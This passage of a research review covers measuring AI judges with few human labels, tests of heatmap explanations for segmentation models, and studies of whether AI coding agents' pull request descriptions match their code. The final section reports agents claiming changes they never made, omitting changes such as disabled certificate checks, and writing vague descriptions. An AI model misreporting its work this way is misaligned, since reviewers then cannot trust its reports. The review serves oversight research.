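Evaluators can save a little more by concentrating human labels on the items where the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The most efficient split has people label 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, while a badly chosen split needs 195 labels for the same precision. But compared with labeling both halves at the same rate, the best split saved at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined, and barely 2% when the judge was only moderately better on one half.

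People also need to keep labeling after a judge has passed a test. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies systems that continuously collect human preferences to rank models. It proves that reliable inference requires continued human labeling when the judge is imperfect. With a perfect judge, the rate of human sampling could shrink toward zero.

All of these methods estimate a rate across many items, so a reviewer with a precise estimate that 22% of claims are false still does not know which ones. The methods can, however, reduce the number of human decisions needed to measure auditing success. An experimenter could treat a proxy metric as the judge and people's correct or incorrect decisions as the human labels. The reduction would again depend on the correlation between the two. If deletion scores had a correlation of 0.3 with correct decisions,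 ρ² would be 0.09, and an experiment that needed 200 human decisions would still need at least 182.

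## Perturbation tests of explanations for segmentation maps

To test a heatmap, researchers change the image and measure how the model's output changes. An image classifier has one score for "dog," so it is obvious what to measure. A segmentation model has a score for every class at every pixel, so researchers have to choose which scores the heatmap should explain before they can draw or test it.

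### Choosing what to explain

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, proposed Seg-Grad-CAM, which adapts a popular heatmap method for classifiers called Grad-CAM. The user picks a class and a set of pixels, which can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. The method then works as follows:

1. Add up the model's scores for the class over the chosen pixels. This reduces thousands of scores to one number.
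2. Take the feature maps from one of the network's inner layers. These are coarse grids that record where in the image the network detects various patterns. For each location on each feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much the number from step 1 would change if the value there changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map, so that each map gets a single weight.
4. Add the feature maps together using these weights and set negative values to zero.

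The heatmap depends on which pixels are explained and which layer of the model is used. When Vinogradova and colleagues explained one pixel of road surface in a street scene, the heatmap mostly marked similar surface. When they explained "sky" over the whole image, it marked a tree most strongly, perhaps because trees help the model recognize sky. Heatmaps from early layers showed edges, while those from layers closer to the output looked more and more like the segmentation itself, which makes them look convincing even though they mostly repeat the model's answer.

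Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) point out in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that Seg-Grad-CAM loses location information because it averages the gradients. Suppose a feature map has only two locations, each containing a car and each with a value of 1, and the user asks about the left car. The gradient is 0.8 at the left car and 0 at the right. Seg-Grad-CAM averages these to 0.4 and marks both cars equally. Seg-XRes-CAM multiplies the value at each location by the gradient there, so the left car gets 0.8 and the right car gets 0. Users can also pool the gradients over small windows. If they use average pooling with a window that covers the whole feature map, the method becomes Seg-Grad-CAM.

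The evidence for this improvement was mostly visual. On sample photographs and CT scans, the new heatmaps looked more like those of RISE, a slower method that covers the image with random masks (2,000 per explanation here) and records the effect of each. Hasany and colleagues also found that their heatmaps tend to be too fine, so the highlighted pixels alone may not be enough for the model to reproduce its prediction.

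Recent medical work still uses very broad targets. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026) segments brain tumors in 3D scans and uses Grad-CAM to check whether the model relies on clinically plausible regions. It sums a class's scores over each block of 128 × 128 × 128 points, so each heatmap explains the sum of more than two million scores. A surgeon who wants to know why the model put the tumor's edge in a particular place would need a much narrower target.

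### A benchmark for region heatmaps

Sakib and colleagues test heatmaps for one target region per image, made up of all the pixels that human annotators labeled as the most common object class. The masked mean probability is the model's average probability for that class over the region. Suppose it is 0.90.

The target deletion drop is the fraction of the region's confidence lost in the deletion test described earlier, in which a program overwrites the top-ranked fifth of the region's pixels with an average value. If the confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.45, the drop is (0.90 − 0.45) / 0.90 = 0.5.

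To compute the off-target deletion drop, the program hides the top-ranked fifth of the pixels outside the region but still measures confidence inside it. If confidence falls to 0.81, the drop is 0.1. The leakage ratio is the size of the off-target drop divided by the size of the target drop, here 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Sakib and colleagues treat low leakage as better because they want a heatmap to assign importance to the object and not to its surroundings.

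Insertion gain reverses the deletion test. The program starts with an image filled with the average value, restores the top-ranked fifth of the region's pixels and measures how much confidence returns. Robustness is the average correlation between the original heatmap and the heatmaps for copies of the image slightly altered by noise, blur, a change in brightness or contrast, or a horizontal flip. The benchmark also records how long each explanation takes.

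The experiments use two collections of annotated photographs, Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD, and three pretrained segmentation models, DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP. They compare Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM, a grid method and a new method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA). The grid method hides one square of the image at a time and records how far the model's confidence for the region falls. DEA combines the grid heatmap with the Seg-XRes-CAM heatmap.

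| Average on SBD | Seg-XRes-CAM | Grid method |
|---|---|---|
| Target deletion drop (higher is better) | 0.223 | 0.453 |
| Off-target drop, ignoring sign (lower is better) | 0.268 | 0.177 |
| Insertion gain (higher is better) | 0.226 | 0.097 |
| Robustness (higher is better) | 0.978 | 0.827 |

The grid method was the best of the four on both deletion measures, and DEA ranked between it and Seg-XRes-CAM on target deletion. Seg-XRes-CAM was the fastest and the most robust, while Seg-Grad-CAM had the highest insertion gain, at 0.281. Shanklin and colleagues proved that faithfulness metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and that happened here with trained models and ordinary photographs.

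The grid method leads on target deletion partly because its heatmap and the metric are computed in similar ways. Both hide parts of the image (squares for the heatmap, pixels for the metric) and record how much the region's confidence falls. DEA shares this advantage because it includes the grid heatmap.

Sakib and colleagues did not run significance tests. They report averages and standard deviations across runs, and some of the deviations are larger than the averages. DEA had a larger target deletion drop than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC, but the runs are not independent because they reuse the same three models and two datasets. If we count only the three models as independent, DEA would have the larger drop on all three by chance one time in eight.

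The score is also unstable for regions where the model gave the correct class a low probability, because the formula divides by the starting confidence. Those are the regions where the model is most likely to be wrong. On VOC, the average off-target drop for Seg-XRes-CAM, ignoring sign, was about 2.57 with DeepLabV3, compared with 0.27 for FCN and 0.12 for LRASPP. Confidence cannot fall by more than 100%, so a value above 1 means that it rose when the program hid the pixels. A value of 2.57 means that confidence more than tripled, which is only possible if it started below about 0.28.

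### What the region scores can miss

The target deletion drop averages confidence over the whole region, including the pixels the program has painted over. If the model stops calling those pixels "dog" but labels every other pixel as before, the region's confidence falls by about a fifth, whichever fifth the heatmap ranked highest. A random heatmap would then score about 0.2, barely less than the 0.223 for Seg-XRes-CAM on SBD. Real models also use neighboring pixels, so hiding a random fifth could have a larger or smaller effect, but the benchmark doesn't include a random heatmap to measure this. Evaluators could avoid the problem by averaging only over the pixels that stay visible.

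Other studies do include a random control. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tests heatmaps for a hand-sign classifier by gradually replacing pixels with a blurred version and measuring the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell sooner. The area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random deletion, so Grad-CAM found pixels that mattered more than most.

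Averages over a region can also hide errors on thin parts. Suppose a dog covers 5,000 pixels and one of its legs covers 100. If confidence on the leg drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the model no longer recognizes the leg, but the average for the dog falls by only 0.016. A heatmap that explains the average will show almost nothing about the leg. Sakib and colleagues found that their heatmaps often covered thin structures and weak boundaries poorly, and note that a fixed grid can miss thin structures. An auditor can explain the leg's pixels separately, but only after noticing that something is wrong there.

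Because the region comes from the human annotation, the target excludes some errors. If the model labels a bush as part of the dog, the bush lies outside the annotated dog, so the benchmark does not require an explanation of those pixels.

A more basic problem with the leakage ratio is that segmentation models do use an object's surroundings. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) searched for the smallest part of the surroundings that a model needs to keep its prediction for an object. In street scenes, bicycles received 22% of the importance when the model labeled riders correctly. When it mislabeled riders as pedestrians, bicycles received 10% and buildings 24%. In another image, a model labeled a cow on a road as a horse. The heatmap marked the surroundings as responsible, and the model recognized the cow once the researchers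 removed them.

Suppose the model labels a rider with a confidence of 0.90, and hiding the bicycle lowers this to 0.54, a relative drop of 0.4. A heatmap that correctly ranks the bicycle as the most important region outside the rider therefore has an off-target drop of 0.4. If its target drop is 0.5, its leakage ratio is 0.8. Another heatmap has the same target drop but ranks a patch of sky first, and hiding the sky changes nothing. Its leakage ratio is 0, so it scores better on the benchmark even though it missed the bicycle. The off-target drop is useful evidence about what the model depends on, but a low value does not always mean that a heatmap is better.

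Hoyer and colleagues also tested this kind of explanation in a case where they knew the correct answer. They placed handwritten digits on textured backgrounds and paired one digit with a particular texture in either the upper or the lower half of the image. Models trained on these images segmented that digit less accurately without the pairing, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut. The grid saliency heatmaps placed over 90% of their background importance in the correct half, while three gradient-based methods placed about 50% there, no better than chance. A leakage score would penalize the grid saliency heatmaps for correctly identifying the shortcut.

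The leakage ratio also depends on the size of the object. If a dog fills 10% of a 224 by 224 image, the target test hides about 1,000 pixels and the off-target test about 9,000. Both tests use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels, so the program hides 9,000 background pixels even if the heatmap gives all of them almost no importance. The ratio therefore does not measure how much importance a heatmap gives to the background, because two heatmaps with the same ranking get the same ratio even if one highlights the background brightly and the other hardly at all.

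Sakib and colleagues found that insertion gain has a different bias, toward broad heatmaps, and they advise against ranking methods by it alone. The test restores the same number of pixels for every method, so the bias does not come from restoring more of the image. Broad heatmaps may score higher because pixels spread across an object preserve more of its outline than the same number of pixels packed into a few squares.

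### Retraining and more natural replacements

Hiding pixels also creates images unlike any in the model's training data. A gray patch on a dog may lower the model's confidence because the patch is unfamiliar, even if the pixels underneath were unimportant. ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a test from 2019, hides the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, then trains a new model on the altered training images. The new model has been trained on gray patches, so if its accuracy is still much lower than the original model's, the hidden pixels probably contained information that the task requires.

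Retraining is slow, and it tests a different model from the one that the heatmaps explain. The shape of the hidden area can also reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap highlights the object, and the program covers it with gray. The retrained model can then answer correctly from the position of the gray patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score. To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on only the shapes of the hidden areas, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For one heatmap method, this classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images.

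ROAD (Remove and Debias) instead fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors and adds a little noise. The four direct neighbors each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. The filled areas are harder to recognize as filled than gray ones, and the model doesn't need retraining. Evaluating one heatmap method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

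ROAD also made the results more consistent. If an evaluator hides the most important pixels first, a good heatmap should make accuracy fall quickly. If the evaluator hides the least important first, accuracy should stay high for longer. With a constant fill and retraining, the two orders produced unrelated rankings of eight heatmap methods (Spearman correlation −0.01). With the neighbor fill, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders.

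These experiments used classifiers, and the fill may work less well for segmentation. If the program hides a patch in the middle of a dog, it fills the patch with colors from the surrounding fur, and the model may reasonably still label it "dog." The model's confidence in that region then hardly falls, even if the hidden pixels mattered. Large hidden areas also become smooth blurs, which are themselves unnatural.

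Researchers still use ROAD in both orders, for example in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026). That paper's deletion test on classifiers includes only images that the model classified correctly. This is a sensible way to get a meaningful confidence curve, but the scores then don't cover heatmaps for wrong predictions, which auditors need most.

*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2026) uses a more natural intervention, replacing the target object with a different but similar-looking one and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. If the model still marks the original object, its prediction came from expectation rather than from what is in the image. However, the method requires a convincing edited image for every case, and it tests the segmentation model rather than an explanation of the model's output. To test a heatmap this way, an evaluator would also need to check whether the heatmap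 predicted the effect of the swap.

Even with natural-looking replacements, a test that measures only the output can miss changes inside the model. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion do not show whether the model processes the altered image through the same internal pathway as the original. A model might recognize a dog from its face in the full photograph but from its fur when only the fur is left. The fur would then get a high insertion score, although the original prediction was not based on it.

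### Randomization checks

Randomization checks test whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. The evaluator replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and draws the heatmap again. If the new heatmap looks the same, the original cannot show what the model learned and may just be tracing edges in the image. Sakib and colleagues cite earlier work in which many heatmap methods were largely independent of the learned weights.

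*READ* (2026), a study of heatmaps for video models, runs this check and another that changes the target class. It includes two controls, a random map and one that always highlights the center, and neither changes when the weights or the class change. The center map is a useful comparison because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so this map could do well on a deletion test without any information about the model.

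A segmentation heatmap needs a third check, in which the evaluator keeps the class the same and moves the target region. In the two-car example, Seg-Grad-CAM would produce the same heatmap for either car if the gradients were mirror images. Hasany and colleagues saw little sign that its heatmaps for real images depended on the chosen region.

These checks are easy to run because they need no annotations or new training, but they can only rule heatmaps out. A formula that turned the model's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did.

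### Replacement, patch size and class in a breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the evaluator's choices affect the results for medical images. Their model classifies a breast MRI scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Each scan therefore has only three scores to explain, but the deletion and insertion tests are the same kind that researchers use for segmentation. The model was right on 57% of the 116 test scans.

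The study compared four ways to remove a patch of the image. Three fill the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the model from using the patch, so it needs no fill. It works only with transformers, the type of network used in the study. The table shows the area under the confidence curve for three of the heatmap methods and a random order, where a lower value is better.

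| Removal method | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods performed about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM, the classifier method that inspired Seg-XRes-CAM, did slightly worse. With attention masking, HiResCAM did clearly better than random. The likely reason for the difference is that the black and white values were far outside the range of real scans, so any patch of them disrupted the model wherever it was. An evaluator who used only black patches could conclude that none of these heatmaps contained useful information.

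Poolpol and colleagues also emphasize that the order of the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, changed with the type of replacement. This is weaker evidence, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every row.

Targeting a specific class had a large effect on the scores. Some heatmaps explain a particular class, such as "malignant," while others show where the model's attention went regardless of class. For a fair comparison, the study averaged the class-specific heatmaps over the three classes to make general versions. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first place to last among the general methods, ahead of only the random order. Heatmaps from the model's last attention layer scored 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from being given a class to explain, although the general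 versions also used the absolute values of the gradients, so averaging was not the only change. For segmentation, the same concern applies to the region as well as the class, since a method given the target region has information that a whole-image method lacks.

The study lists patch size and whether to track confidence in the predicted class or the correct one among the choices that can affect results, but it reports no experiment on either. Patch size is worth testing in segmentation because a patch wide enough to remove a recognizable part of an organ may be much wider than the boundary error a doctor is looking for.

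Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant scan for which all the class-specific heatmaps marked the lesion, yet the methods' deletion scores differed considerably. A doctor who judged the heatmaps by whether they marked the lesion would have approved them all.

### Overlap with human annotations

Many evaluations turn that judgment into a score by comparing heatmaps with regions that people have marked. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses two common versions. The pointing game score is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest value falls inside the annotated region. Intersection over union (IoU) uses a threshold to turn the heatmap into a yes-or-no map, then divides the area that the map and the annotation share by the total area that either covers. If a heatmap marks 400 pixels, an annotator marks 1,000 and 300 are in both, the IoU is 300 / (400 + 1,000 − 300)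 = 0.27.

These scores measure plausibility, because they compare the heatmap with what a person considers relevant, without testing it against the model. If a model identifies cows by the grass around them, a faithful heatmap marks the grass and has an IoU near zero, while an unfaithful one that outlines the cow has a high IoU. For three of its eight datasets, *Saliency-Bench* uses the outline of the foreground object in place of a human explanation, so those annotations don't record anyone's opinion about relevance.

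Segmentation makes this worse, since the annotated region is also the correct output. A heatmap that copies an accurate segmentation has an almost perfect IoU, and Seg-Grad-CAM heatmaps from layers close to the output nearly do this. A faithful heatmap can also score badly because the model needed only part of the object. For example, if a model recognizes a dog from its head, a heatmap that marks only the head is correct. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), which tests heatmaps on everyday photographs, birds, underwater scenes and images of polyps, notes that the heatmaps often highlight only parts of an object while the reference mask covers all of it.

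Zhang, Jiang and colleagues correlated IoU with insertion scores for six heatmap methods and two classifiers. The correlations range from 0.24 to 0.83, but each is based on only eight pairs of averages, one per dataset, so they are weak evidence that IoU can substitute for a faithfulness test. With so few points, an observed correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. Dataset averages also can't show whether heatmaps with higher IoU are more faithful within a dataset.

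The choice of formula can also change which model scores higher here. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worry that large highlighted areas distort IoU, so they also divide the shared area by the heatmap's area alone. In the example above, this gives 300 / 400 = 0.75. On a set of images with annotated features such as horns, their own model scored lower than a competitor on IoU (16.2% against 17.1%) but higher on the new measure (44.6% against 39.3%). The new measure can favor heatmaps that are too small, since a heatmap that marks only one pixel of the object gets a perfect score. The paper reports these overlap scores as "locality faithfulness," although overlap does not test what the model used.

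Annotations can support a faithfulness test if the evaluator first confirms that the model relies on them. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, a paper from May 2026, edits each X-ray to verify that the annotated region drives the model's prediction, and then checks whether heatmaps highlight that region. It tested 11 heatmap methods on six models that answer questions about images, and the methods often failed to identify the evidence that the models had used. Because the region is known to drive the prediction, a miss is evidence against the heatmap. However, the test excludes predictions based on anything outside the annotated region, such as a label printed on the film, and those are the cases where a doctor would most need the heatmap to be right.

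## Descriptions of code changes compared with the changes themselves

Pull request descriptions, which reviewers can check against the diff, can fail in several ways. In the invented examples below, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added line.

A description can claim a change that is not in the diff:

```
- timeout = 30
+ timeout = 60
```

"Raises the timeout to 60 seconds and adds a test for slow connections." The diff contains no test.

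A description can also omit a change:

```
- timeout = 30
- verify_certificate = True
+ timeout = 60
+ verify_certificate = False
```

"Raises the timeout to 60 seconds." This is true, but the program also stops checking the identity of the server it connects to.

Or a description can be too vague to be wrong:

```
- if age > 18:
+ if age >= 18:
```

"Fixes a bug and improves code quality." This would fit almost any diff.

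A reviewer who looks up each of the description's claims in the diff will notice that the test it mentions is missing, but not that it leaves out the change to the certificate check. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read the whole diff and check that the description covers each changed line.

Gong and colleagues found all three problems in real pull requests by AI agents. Two people examined 432 descriptions that matched their diffs only partly or not at all, and sorted them into eight types. Of these, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete. False claims of changes made up 74.0% of the mismatches for GitHub Copilot, while understated scope was the most common problem for Cursor, at 52.8%. These shares don't represent all mismatches, because many of the 432 came from requests that an automatic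 score had flagged, and the score detects some types more easily than others.

### A score for 23,247 pull requests

The score is a formula that Gong and colleagues applied to 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents. The requests come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub, mostly from the first half of 2025. The formula combines three marks between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

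The scope mark measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type mark measures whether the changed files include the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type mark measures whether the wording fits the request's category, such as "bug fix." The study flags a request as a mismatch if s is below 0.61.

Suppose the description with the invented test gets full marks for scope and task type but zero for file type. It scores 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.60, just low enough to be flagged. A description with zero for scope and full marks for the rest scores 0.70 and passes, so an omission that lowers only the scope mark can never trigger a flag. The formula also doesn't account for what the code does, so the first description would score the same if it gave the new timeout as 90 seconds instead of 60.

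To test the score, two people labeled 600 requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.892. Gong and colleagues counted only the misaligned ones as true mismatches and chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on labeled data. They also tested an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts cover similar subjects. This method flags a request when the lists for its description and diff differ too much. The published rates imply that 42 of the 600 requests were misaligned, which gives the following counts.

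| Method | Flagged, of 600 | Correctly flagged, of 42 | Precision | Recall | Share of all 23,247 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 31 | 23 | 0.742 | 0.548 | 1.7% |
| Embedding | about 398 | 33 | 0.083 | 0.786 | 60.0% |
| Both agree | 25 | 19 | 0.760 | 0.452 | 1.4% |

The embedding method has the highest recall only because it flags most requests. Its precision is 8.3%, barely above the 7% expected from flagging requests at random, since 7% of the labeled requests were misaligned. A stricter cutoff might have worked better. The formula is much more useful, but it missed almost half of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

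The formula flags 1.7% of requests in the collection, but the share that are misaligned is about 2.3%. This estimate multiplies the flagged share by precision and divides by recall (1.7% × 0.742 / 0.548), as in the earlier correction for a judge's errors. It is rough because Gong and colleagues drew the 600 requests from different ranges of the score rather than as a simple random sample, so low scores are overrepresented. The formula flags 5.2% of the sample, compared with 1.7% of the collection.

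As a result, the recall of 0.548 is probably too high. Each misaligned request that the formula missed represents more requests in the full collection than each one it caught. Of the 569 unflagged requests in the sample, 19 (3.3%) were misaligned. If that rate held for all unflagged requests, the overall rate would be 4.6%, twice the first estimate. The actual overall rate may be lower, because the sample probably also has too many requests just above the threshold. Reweighting the labeled requests, as with the risk-based samples earlier, would give a better estimate.

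### Language models that read the diff

A language model can compare the meaning of a description with the code, which the formula can't do. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models on commit messages, the short descriptions that accompany saved changes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote accurate messages to be false, for example by adding an invented change, leaving out a real one or giving the wrong purpose. After filtering, the test had 32,160 accurate messages and 19,967 false ones. People checked 700 of the false messages and confirmed that 694 were false.

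The models caught 64% of the false messages on average and accepted 86% of the accurate ones, so they were too lenient. The paper reports these two figures the wrong way round, which makes the models look too suspicious. Its breakdown by type of false message shows the error. For example, the paper gives Llama-3.1-8B a recall of 88%, but that model caught only 16% to 32% of each type. Weighting the types by their size gives 22%, exactly the figure that the paper reports as the model's specificity. The same check shows that the figures for the other five models are also swapped.

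The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20B, caught 80% of the false messages and wrongly flagged 11% of the accurate ones. If 23 of every 1,000 pull requests were misaligned and these rates held, it would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 106 others. Reviewers who received so many false alarms might start ignoring the flags.

The type of error also matters. Given the message and the diff, without examples or extra instructions, gpt-oss-20B caught 96% of messages with an invented change, 81% of those with an omission and 52% of those with a false purpose. The next two most accurate models also did best on invented changes and worst on false purposes. In one case, a change to the database Apache Doris removed a line of debugging code. The altered message gave the purpose as improved monitoring, but the programmer had removed the line because it could cause a bug. gpt-oss-20B missed the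 error with four different ways of prompting. A reviewer with only the diff might also miss it, because the diff doesn't contain the reason for the change.

Descriptions of real pull requests are probably harder to check than the ones in this test. The test's diffs averaged 36 lines, while the median agent pull request that Pham and Ghaleb studied had 90. The filter also kept an accurate message only if Claude Sonnet 4 independently wrote an equivalent one from the diff, which removed many cases where the match was hard to judge. Newer models may do better, but evaluators would still need to measure the models' false alarms on a collection where most descriptions are accurate.

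### From word overlap to embeddings

Well before coding agents existed, researchers scored automatic summaries of code with metrics from machine translation. One of these, BLEU, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a generated text also appear in a reference written by a person. Suppose the reference is "Reject users under 18." The summary "Accept users under 18" shares three of its four words with the reference but has the opposite meaning, while "Require a minimum age of 18" is correct and shares only the number.

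Experiments with human raters confirmed that word overlap is a weak guide. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes a study by Roy and colleagues in which a difference of less than two points between systems, on any metric they examined, did not reliably show that people would prefer the higher-scoring one. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) cites Stapleton and colleagues' criticism that such scores don't fully capture how summaries affect people's comprehension or productivity.

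Several alternatives to word-overlap scores such as BLEU agree better with human ratings. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that other metrics matched people's similarity ratings for individual sentences better than BLEU did, and recommended reporting an embedding score alongside BLEU. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) introduced SIDE, which compares a summary with the code and needs no reference text. According to *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, ratings by the language model GPT-4 agreed best with human scores in one study, while word-overlap scores agreed weakly and could rank systems in the wrong order. However, the review also includes a study in which higher BLEU scores went with higher human ratings.

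High ratings may reflect plausibility rather than accuracy. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, checked accuracy more directly by examining commit messages that three models had written for 268 code changes. They found hallucinations in 14% to 22% of the messages, mostly statements that conflicted with the code. The model with the highest BLEU score had hallucinations in 19.5% of its messages, compared with 14.2% for a model with a lower score.

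They also tested embeddings from CodeBERT, a model trained on both code and ordinary language. They measured how well the similarity between a message and its code change separated hallucinated messages from sound ones, using AUC, the probability that a random hallucinated message scores higher than a random sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The similarity score's AUC was 0.59, which is close to chance and in the wrong direction, since the hallucinated messages tended to be slightly more similar to the code. A formula that combined several metrics, including the models' confidence, reached 0.75 on the messages used to fit it.

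A generated message can have the right topic and many of the right words but still be false. In one example, a code change added support for versions of a protocol below 3, but the message described a fix for "protocol version 3."

### Agents' and people's pull requests

Two papers from January 2026 used similarity scores to compare agents with human programmers. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions directly with diffs in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by humans. Pham and Ghaleb compared each pull request's description with its commit messages. To evaluate the commit messages, they had a model write a new message from the diff and measured its similarity to the real one. They also asked GPT-4o to rate the real message.

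| Comparison | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Description and diff (CodeBERT) | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Description and commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Commit message and a new message written from the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's rating of the commit message | 4 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |

Ogenrwot and Businge concluded that agents' descriptions match their code changes at least as well as people's do. Pham and Ghaleb concluded that agents describe single commits better than people but summarize whole pull requests slightly worse. These results are compatible because Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with the code changes, while Pham and Ghaleb compared pull request descriptions with commit messages. Comparing with commit messages is a poor check on an agent, because the agent usually writes both texts. If it invents a test in the commit message and repeats the claim in the description,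 the two will still agree. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

An average similarity of 0.936 doesn't show how many of the descriptions are true, because no particular score marks the point at which a description becomes false. Among the 24,014 agent requests, the lowest score was 0.72, and half of the scores were between 0.91 and 0.96. CodeBERT might give a high score to almost any description paired with any diff. Pairing each description with a diff from a different request would test this, but the paper reports no such control. If those mismatched pairs also averaged 0.90, a score of 0.936 would mean very little.

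An average can also hide a small number of bad descriptions. If 2% of descriptions were false and scored 0.80, while the rest scored 0.939, the average would still be 0.936. A false description could also score higher than 0.80, because adding one false sentence about a security check to a long, accurate description would barely change its embedding.

The choice of requests also makes the scores look better. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged requests and removed agent requests that had no code changes to compare, so their study excludes cases where a description claims work but the diff is empty. Gong and colleagues' embedding method flagged 60% of requests from the same collection as mismatches, while almost all descriptions seem to match with another embedding model. Neither result means much until people have labeled some of the pairs.

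### Acceptance and merge time

Acceptance rates might show whether people notice false descriptions, if such descriptions lead reviewers to reject code. Gong and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 28.3% of flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. However, 234 of the 406 flagged requests came from GitHub Copilot, and maintainers accepted only eight of those.

| Agent | Flagged requests | Accepted, flagged | Accepted, not flagged |
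|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Among requests from agents other than Copilot, maintainers accepted 107 of 172 flagged requests (62%) and about 83% of the others. Excluding Copilot reduces the gap in acceptance rates from 52 percentage points to about 20. Flagged requests had a lower acceptance rate for every agent, but the difference was statistically significant only for Copilot and Codex.

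Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may be unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it." If an agent writes its plan as the description and then crashes, the description covers changes that don't exist, and a maintainer will probably close the request whether or not anyone reads the description. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examines 306 rejected bug fixes and attributes 23 of the rejections to agent failures, a category that includes requests with no commits.

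Gong and colleagues used regression to control for the amount of changed code, the number of changed files, the type of task and the agent. Flagged requests were still accepted less often and took longer to merge, so neither Copilot's large share of the flags nor the size of the changes explains the whole difference. But the regression did not control for whether the code worked or whether the agent finished the task. Both could affect acceptance directly, and an agent that fails at the task may also be more likely to describe its changes badly. The study is observational, and Gong and colleagues make no causal claim.

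A rejection also doesn't show that anyone noticed the mismatch, because maintainers often close requests without giving a reason. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 654 rejected requests, including 109 by people, and found no explanation for 67.9%. The share was about 81% for Copilot's requests. Some submitters had closed their own requests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 38% of 600 rejected agent requests had no meaningful human review.

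The unexplained share is smaller among requests that people discussed, but it is still large. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, excluded requests without human comments. Of the 353 rejected requests in their sample, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that did not pass its tests. Another 31.2% ended for workflow reasons, such as duplication or long inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Reviewers sometimes notice a false description. Abujadallah and colleagues quote one who wrote, "this PR is not doing what it says." They classify that comment under incorrect or incomplete changes, a category that contains only 17 of their 306 rejected fixes, and they found no clear reason for 151.

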